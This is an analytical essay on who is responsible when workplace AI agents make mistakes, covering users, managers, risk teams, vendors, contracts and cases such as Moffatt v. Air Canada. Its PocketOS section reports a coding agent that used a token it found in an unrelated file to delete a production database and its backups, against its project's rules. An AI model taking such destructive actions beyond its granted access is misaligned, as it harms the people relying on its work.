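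Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the manufacturer was blamed instead of the technicians. Elish thinks this was partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already spent months looking for the cause. A company that wants to treat its employees fairly could likewise find out what happened before it blames anyone.

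Elish doesn't claim that operators are blameless. In her account of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the operators made it worse by shutting off cooling pumps, but the control room had no direct gauge of the water level they needed to know. She writes about public perceptions of fault, mainly in America, not legal liability. Her examples show that people can misplace blame in this way, but a few famous accidents aren't enough to establish how often it happens in an office.

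The retailer's employee is only partly comparable to the Air France pilots, who had to work with a system that other people had designed. The employee built the email system, but presumably did not design the AI model and may not have decided how many customers it could reach.

### When the user has limited control

An agent can send emails faster than a person can check them. Sending 18,000 emails in six hours means sending 50 a minute, and a person who spent 15 seconds on each would need 75 hours to read them all. If users have a duty to check an agent like this, it has to be a duty to test the instructions first rather than to read everything the agent sends.

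Whether a test catches a fault depends on how often the fault appears. If it affects every email, reading one is enough. If it affects one email in ten, a user who reads 20 at random has a 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% chance of seeing it. If it affects one in a hundred, that chance falls to 18%, and a 95% chance requires reading about 300. At the same pace of 15 seconds per email, that takes 75 minutes, which is feasible if the user's manager allows the time.

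A heavy workload also weakens the argument about consequences. In the earlier example, checking cost the employee $25 worth of time. If the manager sets a quota that leaves no spare half hour, and missing the quota costs the employee the equivalent of $300, the employee would have to bear 60% of the damage before checking was worthwhile. Penalties that heavy would give people a strong reason to hide their mistakes, and the company could get the same work checked by relaxing the quota.

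Even strict courts make some allowance for how little time a lawyer had to check a filing. In a Delaware case reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules by filing invented authorities, but she fined only two. The third said he had received the document at the last minute, though he took responsibility for its errors.

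Many users also have little choice about using AI. Báo Hà Tĩnh describes companies that encourage staff to experiment with AI for efficiency but have not decided who is ultimately responsible. It also cites a Thomson Reuters Institute report in which 29% of professionals said they lacked access to AI tools that meet their professional standards. Thomson Reuters has an interest in that finding because it sells such tools, including CoCounsel. Still, the case against the user depends partly on the user having chosen to use AI and chosen the tool, and an employer that requires AI and supplies a poor tool has made both choices.

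An agent's permissions have more to do with the size of an error than with its cause. The retailer's agent could email 18,000 people only because it had access to their addresses and an email account. With a limit of 100 emails, the same faulty instruction would have misled at most 100 customers. The employee may be responsible for the instruction, but whoever could have set a limit shares responsibility for misleading the other 17,900 customers.

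### What the user still has to answer for

People who would hold the user responsible have a good reply to much of this, because an agent's user can often choose when to start it, try it on a few cases and watch what happens. Air France's pilots, by contrast, had about four minutes to deal with an emergency they had not created. If the retailer's employee had checked the sent messages after ten minutes and been able to stop the agent, it would have sent about 500 emails instead of 18,000.

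Defenders of this view can also accept that an employer's bad decisions make other people responsible too, while still holding the user responsible. Kevins fined the supervisor as well as the junior lawyer. The consequences also don't have to be harsh. The junior lawyer in California, for example, was sent for training. Defenders might add that an employee who thinks an agent is unsafe can refuse to run it. That is fair for a senior manager, but less so for a new employee whose boss has just told the whole team to use AI.

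The case for holding the employee responsible is strong when they were free to decide how to use the agent, understood how it could fail, had time to test it and could stop it. If the employer made the agent compulsory and left no time for testing, the employee is responsible only for carelessness they could still have avoided, such as giving a plainly wrong instruction. An employee who only started a system that someone else had set up is even less responsible, but should report honestly what they did and saw.

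## The case for the manager and the case for the risk team

A quarter of Wharton respondents named the employee's manager as responsible. The case for this answer is that managers decide who uses an agent, for which tasks, with how much training and by what deadline. When a company makes an agent compulsory and leaves no time to test it, the order usually reaches the employee through a manager. Managers also answered for delegated work long before AI. If a new clerk sends a customer the wrong invoice, the head of the department has to apologise and explain.

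Donna Wilczek, the product and technology chief at the software company Basware, says in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*: "Accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." In her view, an executive who approves an agent's role is responsible for the design of that role, while an employee who reviews one exception is responsible only for the decision they could actually make. A marketing employee at the electronics company wrote the faulty prompt that put its flagship device on sale at an 85% discount. But a manager who lets an agent set prices could require a second person to confirm any discount above 30%. If the manager never thought of such a rule, that is a separate mistake from the employee's.

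Managers may also misjudge how ready their staff are. In the Wharton survey, leaders were much more likely than employees to think staff had adequate AI training. If the employees are right, some managers are giving agents to people who don't yet know how to use them. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index report* (2026), based partly on a survey of 20,000 workers who use AI, found that culture, manager support and other organisational factors accounted for twice as much of AI's reported impact as individual effort. Microsoft measured benefits, so it is a guess, though a reasonable one, that mistakes follow the same pattern.

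### What a manager can know and check

A manager can't supervise an AI agent without knowing it exists. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *‘Intelligence may be scalable, but accountability is not’* that a report by the consulting firm Accenture and Wharton's AI & Analytics Initiative found that nearly three quarters of knowledge workers use AI, often through tools their employer has not approved. An employee may connect a private AI account to a work mailbox without telling anyone.

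The agents that bypassed IT in Workato's survey may support this objection less than they seem to, because a manager may know about an agent that IT doesn't. The manager may even have asked for it to avoid waiting for IT. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse when the signs are obvious. If a team that used to answer 200 customer emails a day suddenly answers 2,000, its manager ought to ask how.

The other difficulty is volume. Suppose a manager has eight employees, each of whom runs three agents, and each agent takes 100 actions a day. At 15 seconds each, the manager would need ten hours a day to check all 2,400 actions. Checking a random 5% would take only half an hour. But if one of the 24 agents has a fault that spoils a tenth of its actions, the sample has only a 40% chance of including any of the ten bad ones.

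The manager can do much better by checking only the agents that are new or have new instructions that day. If there are three, the same half hour covers 40 actions from each, and the chance of seeing the fault, if it is in one of those three, is more than 99%. This only works if employees tell the manager when they change an agent, which the manager can require.

IBM's *Beyond the black box* (2026), a paper on managing risk in banks and other financial firms, draws a similar conclusion about agents in general. Agents work too fast for people to review every action, so in many cases people do more good earlier, by designing the limits within which an agent operates and making sure it stays within them. On this view, a manager is mainly responsible for the limits and for checking the results often enough to know whether the limits are working. Managers already supervise people in much the same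 way. The head of a call centre, for example, listens to a few calls a week but is responsible for all of them.

The company can hold the manager accountable for a false refund email whether or not the manager could have foreseen it. The manager is to blame only if they did something wrong, such as failing to set a limit, setting an absurd deadline or ignoring a warning. A respondent who meant "accountable" therefore had good reason to name the manager in nearly every case, while one who meant "to blame" would have wanted to know the facts first.

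This view is harder to apply to agents that work across departments. Lichtenberg imagines an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads other agents to order far too much stock. The warehouse manager may never see the orders, and the purchasing manager sees orders that match the reported inventory. Each manager could honestly say that, except for one wrong number nobody was looking at, their team's agents did what they were supposed to with the information they had.

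### The agent boss

Microsoft has promoted an idea that blurs the line between the user and the manager. In April 2025, Microsoft's *The 2025 Annual Work Trend Index* (2025) introduced the "agent boss", a person who "builds, delegates to and manages agents". The full report, *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025), draws on a survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries. It argues that in the most advanced companies even entry-level employees are managers from their first day, because they manage AI. One startup gave a junior marketer AI to run entire campaigns instead of hiring a chief marketing officer.

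That junior marketer is both a user and a kind of manager, so the first two answers in the Wharton survey partly overlap. A respondent who names the user because the user delegated the task to an agent is holding the delegator responsible. So is a respondent who names the manager because the manager delegated it to the user, only one level higher in the company. If these two answers were counted as one, half the sample would have given it, and the chance that two random respondents agree would rise from 21% to 0.50² + 0.25² + 2 × 0.10² ≈ 33%.

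After a mistake, an ordinary manager shares the consequences with a subordinate, who can explain what happened and has a job to lose, but an agent boss has nobody below to share them with. Ordinary managers also tend to get some authority with their responsibility, whereas a junior marketer may be unable to change the agent's access to customer data or refuse the campaign's deadline. A company that calls every employee a boss could end up shifting responsibility to its least powerful staff while the same people keep making the important decisions.

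Microsoft's report acknowledges part of the problem by warning that too many agents per person overwhelm people's capacity for judgment and create business risk. It recommends that companies work out a "human-agent ratio" for each task, but gives no figure for how many agents are too many. Microsoft sells agents and the software for controlling them, so it gains if companies come to see managing agents as part of everyone's job.

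In 2025 the idea was largely a forecast. Only 36% of leaders and 21% of employees could see managing agents becoming part of their own or their team's work within five years. Alexander Feick of eSentire Labs, part of the cybersecurity company eSentire, told ITPro that the main skill for agent bosses would be "delegation with verification", which means getting the work done and being able to prove that the results were sound. eSentire and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, studied 45 security analysts who asked GPT-4 more than 3,000 questions over ten months. The analysts requested an explicit recommendation in only 4% of the questions, so they mostly made the decisions themselves. Their job was easier than an agent boss's because GPT-4 answered questions but took no action.

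### What the risk team can see

Respondents who named the risk team could argue that it has powers that users and managers usually lack. In many companies, central staff approve the tools that employees may use and decide which systems an agent can reach. They may also be the only people who receive reports from every department. Suppose 50 teams use the same agent, and it makes the same mistake once a year in each. Each team treats the mistake as a one-off and fixes it. A risk team that collects the reports sees about one a week and should realise that the agent has a fault.

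A central team could also have set the limit on bulk emails that the retailer's agent lacked. A single limit would have covered every agent with access to customer email, whereas if the job were left to managers, each would have to think of it separately.

### The three lines model

Large companies already have a standard way of dividing this work, called the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors publishes the best-known version. The first line provides the company's products and services and owns the risks of that work. The second line is made up of specialists in areas such as risk, compliance and security, who develop risk practices and advise, monitor and challenge the first line. The third line, internal audit, checks the other two independently and reports to the board.

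In *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), Protecht, which sells risk management software, traces the three lines model back at least to 2003, when Britain's financial regulator observed that many firms were using "three lines of defence". The IIA spread the model internationally in 2013, dropped the word "defence" in 2020 and issued a revised text in July 2026. Mims reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (2026) that the revision keeps the core structure, in which the first line owns the risk and the second stays separate enough to notice patterns.

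The model would divide the retailer's case roughly as follows. Press accounts don't describe what most of these people did, so the last column lists possible failures.

| Line | At the retailer | Its job with the email agent | What it could be at fault for |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The employee and the manager | Run the agent and manage its risks | A faulty instruction, no test, no one watching |
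| Second | The risk team | Set rules for automated email, monitor and challenge | No limit on bulk messages, or ignoring earlier warnings |
| Third | Internal audit | Check whether the other two are doing their jobs | Never checking whether anyone followed the rules |

Under this model, the risk team can't be solely responsible. The IIA's 2020 text says that responsibility for managing risk "remains a part of first line roles", even at banks where the law gives risk staff a separate line to the board. Only someone who has to answer for both the savings and the losses from an agent has a reason to weigh them properly. Suppose an agent would save a department $200,000 a year, with a 5% annual chance of a mistake that costs $1 million. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, so the company should want the agent. A risk team that alone answers for mistakes, and gets no credit for savings, will want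 to refuse it. If the department answers for nothing, it will want the agent even at a 50% chance of the mistake, when the expected loss is $500,000.

Making the risk team solely responsible would also damage its ability to challenge decisions about the agents. If the team ran the agents or made all those decisions, it would be judging its own work, and only internal audit could still object.

### What the risk team can still get wrong

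Under the model, the risk team is still responsible for many kinds of failure. It may approve a tool without testing it, write rules that no one can follow, or receive the same complaint from ten departments and do nothing. It can also be too slow. If approval takes six weeks, employees will find their own tools, and the team will know less about what they are using. IBM's *Chief AI Officers See Where AI Creates Value* (2026) reports that 75% of the AI chiefs surveyed said governance, risk or compliance delays action by AI. Some of those delays were presumably worthwhile, since a risk team also causes a delay when it catches a problem.

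The case for naming the risk team also depends on powers that go somewhat beyond the second-line role. Protecht suggests that the first line should make decisions while the second improves their quality. But a risk team that can veto an agent or sets its permissions is making decisions too. The IIA allows companies to combine first- and second-line roles, and a team that does both should answer for both. If the risk team only advises, a manager who overrules its advice should not blame the team later. If the team gave the email agent unlimited access to customers, it is responsible for that choice, regardless of its place on the company's organisation chart.

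Risk staff also need to be involved early enough to have influence. The consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 662 senior technology leaders between December 2025 and February 2026, and only 11% considered legal, compliance and risk staff critical to achieving their objectives. Deloitte argues that no single function can manage AI risk from end to end, and recommends separate business, technical and risk-oversight owners for each significant use of AI. It also warns against letting the security chief become the default owner of the business outcome. Deloitte's proposal is close to the three lines model, and both come from organisations whose members or clients do such work. The model is a professional convention about who should do what. Banks have long used it, which shows that companies can apply it but is not evidence that it prevents mistakes by agents.

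### Accountability without control

A central team can only set limits on agents it knows about. IBM (2026), which sells AI and AI governance software, worked with the research firm Oxford Economics to survey 2,000 senior technology executives in 33 countries and territories between January and April 2026. Two thirds of the chief information officers and chief technology officers said their companies held them accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Across the whole sample, 70% said business teams were deploying technology faster than IT could track.

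The two-thirds figure needs some caution, because few senior executives "fully" control anything their company does. A finance chief, for example, is accountable for spending without controlling every purchase. The 70% figure is more worrying. An executive can answer for a system run by others if there is a list of such systems and a way to stop them, but not if nobody knows the system exists. The question was about technology in general, so the share for agents could be higher or lower.

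The IT executives in Workato's survey described the same problem. About six in ten thought the technology team knew less about how their company's agents worked than employees elsewhere did, according to UAI Notícias. When Censuswide asked what they would most like to regain, more than four in ten chose the ability to see what agents do in the company's systems, ahead of the ability to audit and reverse an agent's actions. Both surveys questioned people who would benefit from more authority and whose complaints help sell the sponsor's products, so the direction of the results is more reliable than the exact percentages.

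Neither survey is specifically about risk teams. The IIA treats back-office support as first-line work and gives technology security as an example of a second-line concern, so a chief information officer may have duties in both lines. Still, if the people who run a company's systems can't see all its agents, its risk team probably can't either. Both groups may deserve some of the blame for that, since monitoring includes finding out which agents are running. But a user who hides an agent, or a manager who asks for one and tells nobody, deprives the central staff of their best means of prevention.

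IBM also asked about incidents, which it defined as unintended or harmful events that a person had to correct. Companies averaged 54 in the previous year. About 17% took more than four hours to contain, or about nine serious incidents per company. Organisations that built controls into their AI systems had 25% fewer incidents, according to IBM's analysis, and those relying on manual governance faced more risk as they used more AI.

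That result supports central limits over manual approval, which gives a risk team a useful role. It doesn't prove that the controls caused the difference. The organisations with built-in controls also had operating margins 18% higher, so they may have been better run overall. A company that buys the same controls without managing the rest of its business as well may not get the same results.

### Everyone responsible at the top

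Companies could respond by making the board responsible. IIA Belgium's *Statement of Position* (2026) describes boards as the main audience for the revised three lines model, which makes sense because a board answers to shareholders and other outsiders for overseeing the company. According to IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026), 98% of more than 3,200 senior executives in Europe and the Middle East said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level.

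The same executives agreed much less about responsibility lower down. Asked which role was responsible for bad outcomes from AI agents, only 17% chose the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer. If each gave one answer, two executives picked at random would name the same role at most 17% of the time, which is even less agreement than in the Wharton survey. A longer list of roles could explain some of that difference. But the executives, like most of PwC's respondents, were apparently reporting what their organisations had assigned, so the result is also evidence that companies assign responsibility differently.

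Making the board responsible may not change much by itself. Four fifths of the executives said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior executives in the past year, but only 40% of those organisations changed a policy or framework in response, though some incidents won't have required a change. Boards can also hear about a mistake too late. If 18,000 false refund emails go out on Monday and the board hears about it on Thursday, it can't do much about them.

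### Would a Chief AI Officer help?

A Chief AI Officer looks like a natural compromise, because one person has authority over the technology and can be asked about it when something goes wrong. Supporters can cite the Wharton result, reported by Business Wire, that 58% of organisations with a designated Chief AI Officer had strong returns, compared with 24% of those that gave the job to an existing executive.

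This is a correlation, and it could have several causes. Companies whose AI projects are already making money have more reason to create a senior post for AI. Companies that take AI seriously may appoint an officer and also spend more, train more people and choose better projects. The same survey found an even larger gap between companies with one approved AI platform and companies still experimenting (50% against 9%), and there the first group had clearly been working with AI for longer. Some of the people reporting strong returns may also have been the AI chiefs themselves.

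The 58% figure also covers fewer companies than it seems to. Only 28% of all leaders reported strong returns. If the 58% comes from the same group, at most 48% of leaders can work at a company with such an officer, because 58% of that 48% would already account for everyone who reported strong returns. In the 2025 survey, 60% of companies had a Chief AI Officer, but that figure may have included existing executives who had taken on the title along with their other work, which is the arrangement that did worse in 2026.

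More importantly, the Wharton comparison measures returns, not mistakes. Giving agents more freedom could raise a company's returns and also lead to more serious mistakes. In IBM's survey of AI chiefs, 96% of the group whose organisations reported the best results said AI outputs could trigger actions without a person, compared with 40% of the others. But the same group was nearly four times as likely to say it could quickly pause or redirect an AI system without disrupting the business. Agents with more freedom are less dangerous when someone can stop them, though IBM did not report how many mistakes either group had.

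Chief AI Officers also often lack the authority that would justify holding them responsible. IBM questioned 1,667 AI chiefs between April and June 2026, and only 18% had full control over AI investment decisions. *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth* (2026), by the research firm Verdantix, surveyed 306 senior leaders. About 48% had a Chief AI Officer, but only 4% named that officer as the final decision-maker on major AI investments. That is at most about one in twelve of the organisations with such an officer. The chief executive made the final decision at 40% of organisations.

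Investment decisions differ from decisions about a particular agent, and an AI chief might control permissions without controlling the budget. But in IBM's survey of AI chiefs and people in equivalent posts, 39% did not say that decision rights over AI were clearly defined and consistently applied at their organisation. Appointing someone to the job had evidently not settled who decides what at those organisations. An AI chief without clear decision rights could easily become the person Elish describes, who absorbs the blame for a system that others control.

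An AI chief with authority could fix several of the problems that divide the Wharton respondents. The chief could require managers to report new agents, give the risk team the power to set limits, and decide in advance who explains a mistake to customers. But the chief still wouldn't be the right person to answer for one employee's faulty email prompt, because they would know less about it than anyone else involved. Researchers could test whether the post helps by measuring how the number of serious mistakes per agent changes after companies create it, and comparing that with the change at similar companies that don't.

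## The vendor or the company using the agent: law and contracts

A company may have to pay customers for an agent's mistake even if it never decides whether the user, the manager or the risk team was to blame. Press accounts of the Wharton survey don't list the company as a whole among the possible answers. If it wasn't one, a respondent who thought the company should pay and no individual had done much wrong would have had to name a person anyway, say they were unsure, or choose the vendor, as about a tenth of all respondents did.

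### Why the company usually has to pay

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a parked car, the car's owner can sue the delivery company. If the driver hit the car while using the van for a weekend trip to the beach, the company could argue that the trip had nothing to do with the job.

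The false refund emails fit this old rule quite well, because an employee of the retailer wrote a faulty instruction while doing their job. A customer who sued would have to show that the employee was careless and that this caused a loss, but wouldn't have to prove anything about the AI model.

The law is less simple when no employee was careless and only the software went wrong. In law, an "agent" is a person or company with authority to act for someone else. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, explains that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as an agent in this sense. A company therefore can't claim that its software was acting for its own purposes, as the driver at the beach was.

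The attorney Sean Callagy takes the opposite approach in IBTimes Australia's *AI Safety for Business*. He applies the old maxim that whoever acts through another acts personally, which treats the AI much like a human agent. Both approaches place responsibility on the company, but the choice between them could still matter to a customer. Suppose a hotel gives a guest the wrong cancellation deadline. If a clerk carelessly made the mistake, the hotel is liable even if it trained the clerk well. If an AI agent made the mistake and the law treats the agent as a tool, a guest who sues for negligence has to show that the hotel itself was careless, and the hotel can answer that it tested the agent thoroughly.

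Contract law is often stricter, because a company normally has to keep its agreements however careful it was. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Dickinson Wright notes that under the Act, a contract made by a company's software can bind the company even if no person reviewed it. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) raises the question of what happens when a purchasing agent fills a gap in its instructions and commits its user to far more than the user wanted. The Act's main rule on errors protects an individual who makes a mistake when dealing with someone else's system, so it is not much help to a company whose own system made the mistake.

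The electronics company with the mistaken 85% discount might have faced this problem. If the device normally costs $1,000, honouring 700 orders at $150 would lose the company $595,000 in revenue. Whoever wrote the prompt, the company could argue that buyers must have known the price was a mistake, and its terms of sale may have let it cancel the orders.

*When Your AI Agent Gets It Wrong, Who Carries the Can?* (2026), by the Australian firm Astris Law, concludes from three decided cases that the business that deployed an agent will most likely be liable. In one, the hotel comparison site Trivago used an algorithm that misled customers about prices. In another, the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine cancelled trades that its software had carried out at absurd prices. Both systems were much simpler than a modern AI agent. The third, the case lawyers cite most often in this debate, involved a chatbot.

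### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the airline's chatbot, people who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the same answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied within a week. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay.

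Moffatt sought C$880 from Air Canada in British Columbia's small-claims tribunal. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a remarkable submission. Read literally, the argument would also have freed the airline from liability for what its human staff told customers. Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

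That did not settle the case by itself. Moffatt also had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, and C$812.02 in total with interest and fees. (He also made two C$10 slips in adding up the fares, both in the airline's favour. By his own method, the damages should have been C$670.88.)

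The case has little force as a precedent, although many lawyers treat it as a landmark. Business Law Today concedes that it "is not a court decision", and Callagy points out that the tribunal's rulings apply only to the parties in front of it. A few days after the ruling, the legal scholar Steve Hedley wrote to colleagues that it was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases (Hedley, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Moffatt had no lawyer, and Air Canada sent an employee who neither explained the company's main argument nor produced the contract terms it relied on, so a better-prepared company could at least give the tribunal a harder case to decide.

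The result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* is still unsurprising. Sookman (2024) notes that it was an incremental step from earlier law on companies' liability for pre-programmed automated tools. But the decision leaves most of the Wharton question open. Rivers didn't ask which employee had failed to check the chatbot, and he had no information about what kind of system it was or who had built it. If an outside vendor supplied it, the airline's chance of getting the C$812 back would have depended on its contract with that vendor.

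### Can the company recover the money from its employee?

An employer that has paid for an employee's carelessness can sometimes claim the money back from the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), Britain's highest court allowed a claim against a lorry driver who had reversed into his father, a fellow worker. Employers rarely bring such claims, because few employees could pay and the other staff would notice. Some places also restrict these claims by law. California, for example, requires employers to cover losses that employees necessarily incur in doing their jobs.

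Tim Sanders of the software marketplace G2, who is not a lawyer, told IT Brew that he expects liability to fall on companies, and on individuals only for "gross individual negligence". IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?* doesn't report a case of an employer suing over an AI mistake. Respondents who named the user therefore probably didn't imagine that the user would pay 18,000 customers. An employee is much more likely to lose a bonus or a job.

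### The case for the vendor

A vendor is better placed than anyone inside the company to fix an agent's faults. It built the system, may have seen the same failure at other companies, and can correct a fault for all its customers at once. Suppose a fault costs each of 1,000 customers $500 a year, and the vendor could fix it for $50,000. The fix would prevent $500,000 of damage a year, but no customer can make it, and $500 is too little for any of them to sue over. If the vendor bears none of the damage, its only reason to fix the fault is the risk of losing customers, who may each think the problem was their own fault.

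Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, argues for vendor liability on the grounds that AI agents are products. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He predicted that companies would take more care in training agents if they knew they would be liable for the harm. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned at the same hearing that agents often do too much too quickly for people to supervise them in detail. His warning helps the case against the vendor because it weakens the assumption that the customer should have been supervising the agent.

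The main reply is that a vendor sells the same agent to companies whose business it doesn't know. The vendor of the retailer's system couldn't have known which customers were due a refund, and the agent followed the employee's instruction. If vendors had to pay for errors like that one, they would be insuring their customers against carelessness. Suppose half of a vendor's customers are careful and cause $100 of damage a year each, and the other half are careless and cause $1,900 each. A vendor that can't tell them apart would have to raise its yearly price by $1,000 for everyone, so the careful customers would pay for the careless ones.

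There is therefore a good case for holding the vendor responsible for faults that recur across customers, but a poor one for mistakes in a single customer's instructions. Many real incidents involve both kinds of error.

### The deleted database at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small American company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the company's production database, which held the live records its customers relied on, along with the backups. The agent was Cursor, made by Anysphere and running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The cloud provider Railway hosted the database.

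PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch between login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token, which works like a password for programs, that it had found in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data.

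The most recent backup Crane could recover was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane blamed two companies. He accused Cursor of advertising safeguards against destructive commands that did not work, and said the agent had also broken his own project's rules. When he asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had violated. The list is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of an action whether or not it is true. Crane drew a more useful lesson, that written instructions to a model are only advice and something else has to enforce them.

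His complaints about Railway were about that kind of enforcement. Its system had deleted the volume on a single command without asking for confirmation, it kept the backups in the same volume as the data, and its tokens had far more power than their purpose required. He put off the question of whether Anthropic, which made the model, was also responsible. He had also contacted a lawyer, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*.

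Railway recovered the data within days. Its engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied publicly that the command had come with a valid token, so the system had carried it out as it would have for any other program. But in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, he acknowledged that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while the same command from a program took effect immediately. Railway extended the delay to programs. Abdelwahab disputed Crane's claim that every token had full powers, since customers could create more limited ones, but he admitted that Railway hadn't made this option obvious.

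When Tom's Hardware published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that critics blamed Crane, accusing PocketOS of giving the agent too much access. He replied, "Didn’t give it access, it found it."

That answer is only partly convincing. PocketOS did not hand over the token, but it left the token where the agent could read it and had no recent backup outside Railway. Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. But a customer that creates a token for web addresses has no obvious reason to suspect that it can destroy a database. Railway's delay now protects every customer, which is the best practical argument for holding a supplier responsible.

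The case also shows that "vendor" is a vague answer. Anthropic supplied the model, Anysphere the agent and Railway the system that carried out the deletion. To the car rental companies, the vendor was PocketOS. They had paid PocketOS and had not chosen any of the other three, so they would probably have looked to PocketOS for any compensation.

### What vendors' contracts say

The contract between a vendor and its business customer usually determines who pays in the end, and the vendor usually writes it. Dickinson Wright warns that a major provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. These appear to be Meta's Commercial Terms, effective 30 October 2026, which National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* describes as placing all responsibility for AI errors on customers.

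Meta's terms cover business use of its products, such as advertisements, Facebook pages and WhatsApp Business accounts. A company accepts them by continuing to use those products. It can opt out of the arbitration clause, but if it objects to anything else, Meta tells it in the notice to stop using the products for business. A restaurant that gets most of its bookings through Instagram is unlikely to stop using it over a clause about AI.

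OpenAI's older *Business terms* (2023), since replaced, were less blunt. They made a customer responsible for all activity under its account, including whatever its end users did. OpenAI went further in November 2026 with the terms for its ChatGPT Business Hub, a service that shows businesses how they appear in ChatGPT. The original terms seemed to make businesses give up legal claims unrelated to the service. OpenAI changed them on 18 November, hours after a reporter first asked about them. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that businesses still waive some claims arising from their "Business Agent", a chatbot for the individual business. One lawyer thought a customer could still sue for money, though it might not be practical.

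These clauses bind only the companies that agreed to them. Suppose a vendor supplies a shop's AI agent under terms that make the shop "solely responsible", and the agent wrongly cancels a shopper's order. The shopper never agreed to those terms and can still sue the vendor if the law provides grounds. But the clause makes it harder for the shop to recover from the vendor whatever it has to pay the shopper. If the shop has also promised to indemnify the vendor (cover its losses), the shop may have to pay even when the shopper wins a lawsuit against the vendor.

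Larger customers can sometimes negotiate. According to advice for manufacturers on Mondaq, a site where law firms publish articles, a contract for a system that acts without human approval should have a realistic liability cap (the most the vendor will pay), an indemnity for claims by outsiders and suitable insurance. If a company pays $2,000 a month for an agent and the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, the vendor pays at most $24,000. If the agent makes a $300,000 mistake that is wholly the vendor's fault, the customer bears the other $276,000.

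The same advice warns about clauses that exclude consequential damages, such as lost sales, which may be most of the loss when an agent sends the wrong message to thousands of a company's customers. It also recommends that the contract give the company access to logs of the agent's decisions. Without them, the company may be unable to show that the product was at fault rather than its own instructions, and a high cap on the vendor's liability would be of little use.

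If the 2026 sample resembles the 2025 one, most of Wharton's respondents work at large companies, which are in a better position to negotiate than PocketOS was. Some who named the vendor may have known that their company's contract makes the vendor responsible. But a respondent who named the vendor on principle may work for a company that has already agreed to take responsibility itself.

### Laws, bills and lawsuits

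The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents. Courts apply older law on negligence, contracts, products and hacking, and legislators have begun to add to it. The table covers the main measures as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Whom it reaches | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Defendants who developed, modified or used the AI that allegedly caused harm | In force since 1 January 2026 |
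| AI Agent Accountability Act (US) | Operators and developers of agents that hack | A bill, announced on 1 October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act (US) | Companies whose AI systems cause harm | A bill from September 2025 |
| *Mobley v. Workday* (US) | A vendor of AI hiring software | A court has let the claim proceed |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers of defective products, including software | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
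| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk AI systems | Originally due on 2 August 2026; the European Commission proposed a delay |

#### California's AB 316

AB 316 stops a defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law's text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, leaves every other defence in place. A company can still argue that its AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was more at fault. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, calls the law "a simple but powerful guardrail", and Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

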